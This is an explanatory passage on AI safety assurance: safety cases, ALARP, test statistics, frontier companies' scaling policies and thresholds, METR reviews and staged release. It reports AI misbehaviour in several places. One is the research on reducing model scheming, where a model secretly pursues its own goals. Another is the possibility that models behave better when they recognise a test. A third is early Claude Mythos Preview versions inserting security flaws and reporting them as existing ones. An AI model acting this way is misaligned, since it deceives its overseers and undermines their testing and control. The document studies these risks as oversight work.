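By now the clinic has a long list of constraints and a folder of test results. A safety case arranges them into an argument that someone else can check. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, and evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a test result. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. If the agent handled 300 invented patients correctly, for instance, the argument has to include reasons to expect that the agent would handle real patients correctly too.

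The clinic's top claim might be: "Version 3 of the agent is acceptably safe for renewing 60 listed drugs for adults registered at this clinic, provided that a doctor handles every request it passes on." The sub-claims could look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team has found the important hazards | The STPA, checked by a pharmacist from another clinic | The diagram matches how the clinic really works | Receptionists also renew prescriptions by phone |
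| The agent passes on requests that need a doctor | Tests on invented patients and old requests | Test patients resemble real ones | Real patients forget symptoms or hide them |
| Doctors catch the agent's mistakes | A trial with mistakes planted among the renewals | Doctors have time to read each case | After hundreds of correct renewals, doctors approve without reading |
| The clinic notices harm and acts on it | Monthly checks of records and a practice recall | Harmed patients contact the clinic | They go to a hospital that doesn't tell the clinic |

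A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false, or why the evidence might not support it. The writers search for defeaters deliberately, answer those they can, and record the rest as open. The defeater in the last row is realistic, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report harm to patients from a renewal only if it becomes aware of the harm.

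The third row is also hard to support. Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the agent recommended in the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A second physician reviewed the case if the first wanted more information, and at least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. But the sample was small, the reviewers worked with the company, and they judged each case on the information the agent had gathered, so they could not object to a risk, such as a pregnancy, that nobody had asked about. Utah has since begun an independent review.

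This also shows why a safety case has to connect its sub-claims. If the agent and the doctor rely on the same incomplete record, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the doctor adds much less protection than the table suggests.

Safety engineers start writing the safety case while they design the system and keep revising it until the system is retired. If the clinic adds a drug or switches to version 4, the old top claim no longer covers what patients are using.

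### Accepting the risk that remains

Someone has to accept the residual risk, and safety engineers call this person or organisation the risk owner. The owner should be able to see what the team did about each hazard and why it stopped there.

Much British safety regulation requires owners to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

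Suppose a pharmacist could check every apixaban renewal for £30,000 a year. If the checks prevented harm that the clinic values at £100,000 a year, the clinic would have to pay for them. If they prevented £20,000 worth of harm, they would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the clinic would probably still have to pay, because £30,000 is not grossly out of proportion to £20,000. If they prevented only £1,000 worth, the clinic could do without them and accept the remaining risk.

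Critics complained that Doctronic's agent worked without patients' full medical records, so the Utah office considered requiring either access to those records or an appointment with a clinician by phone or video. It decided instead that Doctronic should recommend these steps and record the reason when a patient declines. A requirement would have shut out some of the people the pilot was meant to help, and the office cited an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The office expected a requirement to improve safety only modestly, since the list already excluded many of the drugs for which records matter most. It also argued that pharmacists and telehealth services often renew prescriptions with little information, and that the pilot would produce valuable data.

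This resembles an ALARP argument, but it has no figure for the harm that full records would prevent, so nobody can check whether the burden is out of proportion. The comparison with pharmacists is also weaker than it looks. The office itself notes that pharmacists talk to patients face to face, and that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

It is also sometimes unclear who bears the risk. Doctronic's terms of service excluded liability for medical malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals made under the pilot. Liability matters to anyone who thinks the creator of a risk must justify it, because a company that doesn't pay for harm has less reason to look for it.

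### How much a clean test can prove

The clinic could perhaps skip most of this and rely on testing to find the agent's common errors, but the number of tests needed to find rare ones soon becomes impractical.

Suppose each renewal has the same chance *p* of a harmful error, and one renewal doesn't affect another. The chance of *n* renewals without any error is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on *p*, statisticians look for the error rate at which a clean run would be so lucky that it happens only 5% of the time:

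(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3, and for small *p* the denominator is about −*p*, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, the clinic can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1 in 100. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 clean trials. If one of those 30,000 trials had an error, the clinic could only show a rate below about 1 in 6,300.

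In Utah, physicians were to review the agent's output for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). If each patient counts as one trial, finding no harmful renewals would still leave an upper bound of 1.2% on the rate of harmful renewals. A clinic that handles 1,000 renewals a month could not rule out 12 harmful ones. In the pilot's second phase, the company plans to check only one case in ten, so it would take 300,000 renewals to collect 30,000 reviewed ones.

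The rule also depends on two assumptions that are easy to break. The first is that the trials are independent, but Doctronic says many patients return for a second or third prescription, and the same gap in one patient's record can cause errors in all three. The second is that the trials are representative of later use, but *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop of researchers in Philadelphia, warns that any new patient may differ from those in a medical system's training data.

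In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The table gives the distances needed at 95% confidence, and how long 100 cars would take to cover them, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if the test has no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
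| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting this | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

If self-driving cars were 5% safer than human drivers, it would take 215 billion miles of driving to show the difference. Google's fleet drove itself about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers need other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies, and that some uncertainty will remain even then.

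Critics of the safety-first view can use this result too. If nobody can prove before release that a car rarely kills, a demand for such proof amounts to a ban. The engineers answer that they never meant to rely on testing alone. Suppose the clinic runs 300 clean trials of the agent and then plants 300 errors for the doctors, who catch them all. Each layer then probably fails less than once in 100 times. If the layers fail independently, a harmful renewal gets through less than about once in 10,000 times, after 600 trials instead of 30,000. But this reduction in trials depends entirely on independence, which the clinic can establish only by studying the design. If the doctors read the same faulty record as the agent, the calculation doesn't hold.

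### Safety cases for frontier models

Since 2024, researchers have tried to write safety cases for frontier models, and the UK's AI Security Institute has a research programme on them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks. Most attempts so far are sketches and templates. Some use an inability argument, that the model lacks the skill to cause a given disaster. Others use a control argument, that monitoring and restrictions would stop the model even if it tried.

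Feakins and colleagues think this work uses the name of the safety case but too little of its method. In many of the sketches, the developer tests a finished model, finds no dangerous behaviour and concludes that it is safe to deploy. In one template, the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks is supported only by evidence, with no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

They sketch an alternative that follows the model from training to use. One of its two example hazards is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer can't remove every relevant text from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse such requests. That training is imperfect and may also make the model more likely to flatter its users. The developer therefore also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Someone then has to accept the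 remaining risks, including the flattery.

They interpret a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research in the same way. The two organisations used this second method to reduce scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. The remaining scheming may be residual risk that the developer accepts. If a 1% rate held in ordinary use, a model that performs a million tasks would still scheme in 10,000 of them. The true rate might be higher if models behave better when they recognise a test.

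ALARP is difficult to apply at this scale. Feakins and colleagues note that even a tiny chance of human extinction makes the severity seem infinite, and they suggest that ALARP eases the problem. It's hard to see how it does so by itself. If the harm is infinite, no safeguard is too expensive, and the developer could never stop adding them. Someone first has to put a finite value on the catastrophe or decide what probability is low enough to ignore, and engineers have no special authority to do either.

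### Objections to safety cases for AI

**Safety cases are difficult to make for a general-purpose model because it has no defined task.** Functional safety standards have the same problem. Nobody knows what people will use the model for, and Lee and colleagues add that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training.

Defenders reply that a developer can narrow the claim. It can argue only that the model won't help an amateur build a weapon, or that the model is no more dangerous than the system it replaces. Lee and colleagues offer templates for these arguments and want developers to update them with data from live use. Narrowing the claim makes the task manageable but provides less assurance. Some writers count only disasters with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and a safety case limited to those would give the clinic no information about apixaban.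 Comparison also has a weakness, since nobody may ever have shown that the older system was safe.

The list of hazards will never be complete. Engineers accept this for every complex system, so they search methodically and keep a log that they add to with experience. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) seems to help with the search. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied it to a published sketch of a control argument and found that it could identify causes that less structured analysis may miss. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to derive the constraint that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed a model's actual capabilities and autonomy. Developers could check this constraint throughout the model's life.

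The answer is more convincing for the clinic than for a frontier developer. A hazard the clinic overlooks may harm a few patients before someone notices and switches the agent off. With a frontier model, the first accident from an overlooked hazard could be very large, and a log that grows with experience would be updated too late to prevent it.

**People write safety cases to persuade.** A developer that wants to launch will look for reasons to launch, and a well-organised document can make weak reasons look strong. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases worsen people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that a developer can stop testing once it has one compelling case.

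Feakins and colleagues consider this a misreading of good practice, in which safety evaluation continues until the system is retired. But they acknowledge that safety engineers call the problem "paper safety", meaning documents used merely to rubber-stamp a decision. Some AI researchers want reviewers to read a second document, a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence has already examined and rejected risk cases. Listing defeaters is a less drastic way to include the opposing arguments.

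*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents an example safety case. It builds on a Google DeepMind case that relied on an inability argument, and adds control measures at a company called RobotCorp. The writers collected defeaters from the earlier case, a group brainstorm and their own drafting. They found that many would be fatal to an inability argument on its own, and saw a strong case for dropping that branch. They also withdrew a claim that two forms of oversight were equivalent, because they had no evidence for it. Several defeaters remain open. The writers take this to mean that the case needs more evidence or argument, not that it must fail.

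So writers can use a safety case to find holes in their own reasoning. These writers were working on an example, though, and presumably had no launch date to meet. A company under pressure could list the easy defeaters and leave out the one that would stop the release, and a reader would need to know the system well to notice.

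## The view that release should follow limits set in advance: thresholds and safeguards

A developer is less likely to bend its reasoning to suit a launch if it decides what would stop a release before it has a model to release. Supporters of this approach accept that nobody can prove a frontier model safe for everything its users might try. They instead want the developer to decide in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards each ability calls for. The developer then tests every new model for those abilities. If it finds none, it may release the model with ordinary precautions; otherwise it must wait until the matching safeguards work.

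Before shopping for a new prescription agent, the clinic could apply this approach on a small scale by deciding that a pharmacist must approve every dose change an agent makes. If the next version can only repeat existing prescriptions, the clinic doesn't have to hire anyone, but if it can change doses, the clinic must hire a pharmacist or leave that feature switched off. A manager who hoped to save the salary could then argue for an exception only by reopening a decision that everyone remembers.

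### Why decide early

The case for setting limits in advance is largely about money. By the time a frontier model finishes training, its developer has spent heavily on it, and customers and investors are waiting. Anyone who defines "too dangerous" at that point knows which definition would allow the launch and is under pressure to choose it.

Written limits also help outsiders. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company that never states how much risk it will accept still accepts some amount, which it sets through its choice of safeguards. Outsiders can't examine that limit unless the company writes it down, and a written limit also lets them see when the company weakens it.

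This approach takes less work than a full safety case for every release, because most of the effort goes to the few models that come near a threshold. It can also get safeguards built sooner, since engineers who expect the next model to cross a threshold have a reason to start on its safeguards during training.

Capability thresholds work for harms that need a skilled model, such as help with a biological weapon, but they are less suited to harms caused by a model's mistakes. The clinic's booking assistant was dangerous because it was bad at its job and treated chest pain as routine, so a list of dangerous abilities would not have caught the problem.

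Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, and by the end of 2025 twelve companies had similar policies. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Under the 2025 version of the policy, the company could deploy a model if it was far enough from every threshold, or if it had crossed one and the company had added the required safeguards and tested again. Anthropic loosened the pledge to pause in February 2026, and it is now less clear what a threshold obliges the company to do.

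### From threat model to signature

The procedure is easiest to follow through one kind of harm, such as chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). This version took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

The developer starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm and how an AI system would add to their abilities. Anthropic describes two kinds of attacker. One is a person or group with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who wants to make a known weapon but lacks the general skill. The other is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. It wants to create a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as Covid-19, but can't recruit any of the few hundred specialists in the world who know how to develop one.

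This step is hard because a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Ziosi and colleagues say that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, and find that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

Anthropic sets a capability threshold for each threat model. A model crosses the lower threshold if it could significantly help amateurs obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the specialist that attackers lack, from designing the weapon to disseminating it. Both thresholds depend on what real attackers could do with the model, so someone has to judge from test scores whether it has crossed them.

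An evaluation can show that a model has an ability, but a poor result may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough to bring it out. Suppose a model solves a difficult step in one attempt out of 20. A tester who asks once will probably record a failure, but an attacker who asks 50 times and can recognise a good answer has about a 92% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92). In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had left out repeated attempts and that some had not prompted the model to reason step by step, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

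To allow for such gaps, a developer can act while its models still seem to be some distance from the threshold. The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. Testing after every fourfold increase then leaves some room even in the worst case, where a model falls just short of triggering action at one test. Its effective compute can grow fourfold before the next test, and the dangerous ability would still be a further 1.5-fold increase away.

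Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be. It also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer. The science is immature, but that doesn't justify leaving the margin to judgment. An engineer who is unsure how strong a beam is puts less weight on it. Without a fixed number, the people who want to launch also decide how much uncertainty is acceptable.

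If a model crosses the threshold, the developer has to show that the safeguards work. Anthropic's plan from 2024 had four layers:

- Access controls match the safeguards to the user, so that a vetted researcher may see answers that the public can't.
- Classifiers, which are separate models that read requests and answers as they pass, block dangerous ones immediately.
- A slower check looks at conversations afterwards, for example with a cheap model that refers anything suspicious to a stronger one.
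- If someone still finds a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards, staff patch it and retrain the classifiers.

Testers then attack these layers. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, and in February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as much as all of them together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated attacker, compared it with the rewards programmes it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal is a good one because it compares the company's testers with independent people who have a financial reason to succeed. However, Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal, and both groups of attackers may have missed the same jailbreak.

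Anthropic puts the results in a risk report, where it describes the threats, the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. It publishes a report every three to six months, not with each model. A model released between reports gets its own analysis if it is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed publicly. If Anthropic concludes that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so the model may already be in use when outsiders first read about the danger.

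The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide whether development and deployment go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board normally has no veto, but both it and the Trust must explicitly approve the report if the executives rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models already create much of the danger.

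Anthropic also gives the full report to at least 200 employees, who can report breaches of the policy anonymously. These employees may be a stronger check than the board's notice, since they are most likely to know whether the report's claims are true.

### Three companies' limits compared

OpenAI and Google DeepMind use the same basic method, but they list different risks and attach different consequences to them. The comparison below uses Anthropic's current policy, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

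| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned models; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
| Thresholds | Four, each described in words | "High" and "Critical" levels for each risk | "Critical capability levels" within each risk |
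| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |
| If safeguards fall short | No automatic stop, except in some situations that depend on rivals | No release at High; no further development at Critical | No general release until the reviewers accept a safety case |

OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, so its stops are less absolute than they look in the table.

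Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 because it feared cyberattacks, even though it has no threshold for them. A company can evidently have good reasons, beyond those on its list of thresholds, to hold back a model. The people who made the decision deserve credit, but the list was a poor guide to it, because a customer or regulator relying on the list would not have expected the restriction.

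The companies also set different thresholds for the same hazard. All three worry that AI could speed up AI research so much that safety work falls behind. In OpenAI's 2025 version, one way to reach the Critical level was for AI to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep this up for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace.

Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress means. Suppose that in an ordinary year a company triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods. Its effective compute then grows 3 × 3 = 9 times in one year and 9 × 9 = 81 times in two. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so effective compute would need to grow about 81 times in a year, not 18. Making every researcher twice as productive wouldn't necessarily achieve this, since twice the input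 rarely produces twice the progress.

The pace must be double what the company would expect without much help from AI, and also double the fastest pace it has sustained over at least three generations of models without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. A model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost would also meet the threshold.

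Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July version addresses the case where progress from human effort slows, AI tools make up the difference, and the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic doesn't count this as crossing the threshold, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. This is defensible because the company wants to detect when AI progress starts to accelerate itself, and a constant pace doesn't show that. But it also means that a company could come to depend on AI for much of its research, which creates opportunities for sabotage, without that dependence alone crossing the threshold. The separate threshold for misaligned models has to cover that risk.

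### How the written commitments score

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI compared all twelve frameworks with practice in aviation, nuclear power and finance. They used 65 weighted criteria, which covered finding, analysing and treating risks, and governing the process. They scored each company on each criterion, gave quotations to support the score, and suggested an improvement.

Anthropic had the highest total, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", which is what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion:

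| Area | Median company | Best existing practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governing the process | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Overall, the hypothetical company that copies existing practices would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where other industries have already worked out what to do. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero. A company could start closing these gaps without any scientific advance, for example by hiring a risk officer as soon as next month.

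Scores for analysis have a low ceiling for a different reason. Nobody yet knows how to do some of that work well. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them. Most scored close to zero on looking for kinds of risk they hadn't already listed. On loss of control over a model, companies tended to describe research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would apply.

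The researchers would like each limit to pair a measure of risk with a measure of safeguards. If the risk measure reaches a set level, the safeguard measure must reach a set level too, and if it can't, the company pauses. To invent an example, suppose a model raises amateurs' success at planning a dangerous experiment from 10% to 30%. The company would then have to show that skilled attackers need more than 200 hours to get past its filters. Anyone could check later whether the company had kept to this rule.

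The percentages reflect one organisation's idea of good practice, because the criteria come from an earlier proposal that shares an author with the study. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgment, and that they measured whether a commitment is present in the text, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. A careless company with a precise document would therefore outscore a careful one with a vague document. The scores also date from December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy. They are better evidence of what outsiders can hold a company to than of how safe its models are, and on that narrower subject they are fairly damning. Most companies write that they "may consider" pausing, or will act "as appropriate", and no one can show that a company has broken such a promise.

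Anthropic has an answer to part of this criticism. It used to specify controls and tests in advance, but found that new research made them obsolete. So it now prefers to specify what a developer must be able to argue, for example that small groups won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the developer's products or stealing its models. Engineers then don't have to install controls that no longer help. But Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of what counts as a strong argument.

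The disagreement is partly about what to set in advance. A developer can set the required result and leave the method open. The clinic's rule that its assistant may miss at most one emergency in 200 still applies when a better filter comes along. Frontier developers can't write every limit that way, because nobody can measure how often a model would lead to an engineered pandemic. But they can count jailbreaks and the hours it takes to find one, and few have committed to a figure for either.

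Ziosi and colleagues place the deployment decision in the stage of risk management where an organisation compares its risks with criteria it chose earlier. If the criterion is that risks be "acceptable", the organisation has little to compare them with. It then has to decide what counts as acceptable just before launch, which is what supporters of advance limits wanted to avoid.

### A verdict of low risk

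In the autumn of 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined this approach in two serious outside reviews of Anthropic's August risk report. In October it reviewed the section on misaligned models in high-stakes settings. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

Limited ability is a legitimate reason to release a model. Anthropic's policy allows a developer to rely heavily on it when a danger first becomes plausible, and a safety engineer would recognise this as an inability argument. But the argument soon stops applying as models become more capable. It provides little evidence about whether the next model would behave well, or whether the company's monitoring would catch it if it didn't. Safeguards have to be ready by the time the argument fails, and a developer that has passed several gates on limited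 ability alone has had little practice gathering evidence about behaviour and monitoring, which is harder to produce.

In November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold for automated research, although Anthropic had said they had not.

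In the public report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than the threshold factor of two. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version, and that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Nobody can measure the pace of research to within 2%, so 1.97 and 2 are in practice the same result. With a margin of a quarter below the threshold, the company would have acted at 1.5. Anthropic writes in the policy that earlier thresholds, with less demanding safeguards attached, may be sensible.

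Outsiders can't settle the matter, because they can't see the data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. The reason for the redactions is respectable, since speeding up rivals would make the underlying problem worse. But the public has to rely on METR's word instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement but less than supporters hoped to gain from limits that anyone could check.

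### What happened when Anthropic met its threshold

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for AI research as its policy then defined it. But it added that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model to avoid relying on those assessments alone.

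Anthropic announced the decision in the documents for its stock market listing. Zinner traces it through three versions of one paragraph. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it might be about to meet the threshold. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

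A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, then Anthropic's newest released model, had said that Anthropic did not think the model met the threshold. The system card called this assessment uncertain and said the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. This is compatible with the later statement, which concerns where the company's research is heading rather than a single model.

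Acting on an expectation makes sense here because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research that caused it, so a company that waits for them will add its safeguards late. But a forecast is even harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic didn't say in the filing which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page two days later.

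Under the policy, meeting this threshold does not stop anything automatically. For each threshold Anthropic publishes two lists, one of what it plans to do itself and one of what the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk reliably low. For automated research, its own plans are:

- ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers;
- complete logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or by other AI systems;
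- systematic studies of how its models tend to behave, including attempts to fool the company's own auditing methods;
- internal attacks on its safeguards that find more than outside jailbreakers do;
- risk reports on all of this, with review by at least one independent outside expert.

Some of this work was well under way before November. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, and it met the goal for internal attacks in October. Supporters of advance limits can reasonably count this as a success, because the company had named the work before it needed the results.

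The list for the industry is much more demanding. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that neither attackers backed by a leading state nor a malicious insider, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also argue that its models are unlikely to cause one on their own. Since AI systems may by then be doing much of the analysis, it should consider whether they have tampered with the evidence. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to meeting these recommendations on its own.

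The gap between the two lists is the weakest point of the approach as Anthropic now practises it. In the original design, the safeguards attached to a threshold were meant to make the risk acceptable. Now a company can cross a threshold, do everything on its own list, and still fall short of what it believes safety requires. Anthropic argues that if only the careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. Whether or not that is right, a threshold of this kind serves as a warning and a plan for further work, but only sometimes prevents a release.

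Even the outside review may not be required yet. The policy requires one when a risk report has significant redactions and covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. But Anthropic based its November decision on future models, so on a strict reading no existing model has crossed the threshold, and the requirement would begin with a later one. Anthropic wrote in its filing that it was still evaluating the implications and would report further.

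The most visible step came on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks. The delay was meant to improve the security of the weights and the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches human intentions and values. It applied to training, although some headlines described a delayed release. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, was moving more than 100 others, and could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

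Anthropic's policy doesn't require a delay at this threshold, so the company's leaders chose to delay the model when they could have gone ahead. They made that choice just after the company had concluded that its future models, including this one, would speed up research dramatically. Amodei said that no specific incident or concern had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In January, the same leaders will decide whether the company has met that standard.

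Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, and the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). This puts a check at the start of internal deployment, and anyone with access to the company's records could verify the date. Two weeks is short, however, and Amodei wants the industry to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days when a model is significantly more powerful than those before it.

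In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes that legislation on frontier AI should block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This is close to the rule in Anthropic's 2025 policy, but it would apply to every developer, and companies could not rewrite it themselves.

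## The view that systems should be released in stages

Supporters of staged release want a developer to give a system to a few users, watch what happens, fix what goes wrong, and then give more people access. They expect the developer's thresholds and tests to miss some dangers, because it can set thresholds only for dangers it has thought of and can test for those only in situations it knows how to imitate.

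Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Anthropic. Before its staff began using Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, a team spent 24 hours testing an early version in about a dozen ways. The team found no coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. Anthropic then saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, and it acknowledges that the 24-hour check caught none of the most worrying behaviour. That behaviour occurred in long working sessions on networked computers, which the automated tests could not easily imitate. It was also rare. When Anthropic asked early versions to look for security flaws, they occasionally inserted a flaw and reported it as an existing one, but clearly dishonest acts of this kind made up fewer than two in a million of the model's responses.

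### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations and the developer runs 10,000 test conversations. The failure has about a 10% chance of appearing in the tests (1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). In a rollout of one million conversations, it should appear about ten times, and the chance that it never appears is about 1 in 22,000.

| The failure occurs once in | Chance of appearing in 10,000 tests | Expected number in a rollout of one million |
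|---|---|---|
| 1,000 conversations | Almost 100% | 1,000 |
| 10,000 conversations | 63% | 100 |
| 100,000 conversations | 10% | 10 |
| 1,000,000 conversations | 1% | 1 |

Real users bring problems that no tester imagined. Even a million tests before release would miss these problems, because the people who invent the test conversations would leave the same things out of all of them.

A small rollout also limits the damage. If a service handles 100 million conversations a week, this failure would occur about 1,000 times in the first week of a full release, but only about ten times in a release to 1% of users. If one affected user in 20 complains, however, the developer has only about a 40% chance of receiving any complaint about those ten failures, so good monitoring matters as much as the size of the rollout.

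### How developers run a staged release

The developer first has to choose the early users. Vetted partners are unlikely to misuse a system, but they may use it differently from the public. A random 1% of customers is more representative, but may include fraudsters.

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) covers most of the other tools in its checklist for hosted frontier models. The developer checks who its users are, filters content, and limits how many requests each account can send, which limits how much harm one account can do before anyone reacts. It decides in advance when to restrict a model to fewer uses, suspend it for repairs, or retire it. The developer can also respond to ordinary faults by rolling back to the previous version, but this is quick only if that version is still ready to run.

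The developer also needs criteria for moving to the next stage, and these are harder to write than they look. The clinic with the booking assistant might start by sending it 5% of messages. The clinic gets 20 emergencies a month, so the assistant would receive one a month on average. If it misses one in ten, the first miss would take an average of ten months to appear.

A better first stage would be to run the assistant in the background on every message while the receptionists write the real replies. No patient is at risk, and the clinic can compare the assistant's answers with the receptionists' on all 20 emergencies. Anthropic did something similar in its 24-hour check, when it replayed a week of real requests from its staff. Even so, the clinic would need about 600 emergencies without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the assistant misses fewer than one in 200, and that would take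 two and a half years. A supplier with 50 such clinics could collect them in under three weeks. Staged release therefore suits large developers much better than small ones, at least for rare failures.

### GPT-2: nine months for four sizes

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but declined to publish the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributed the decision to concern that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for a discussion.

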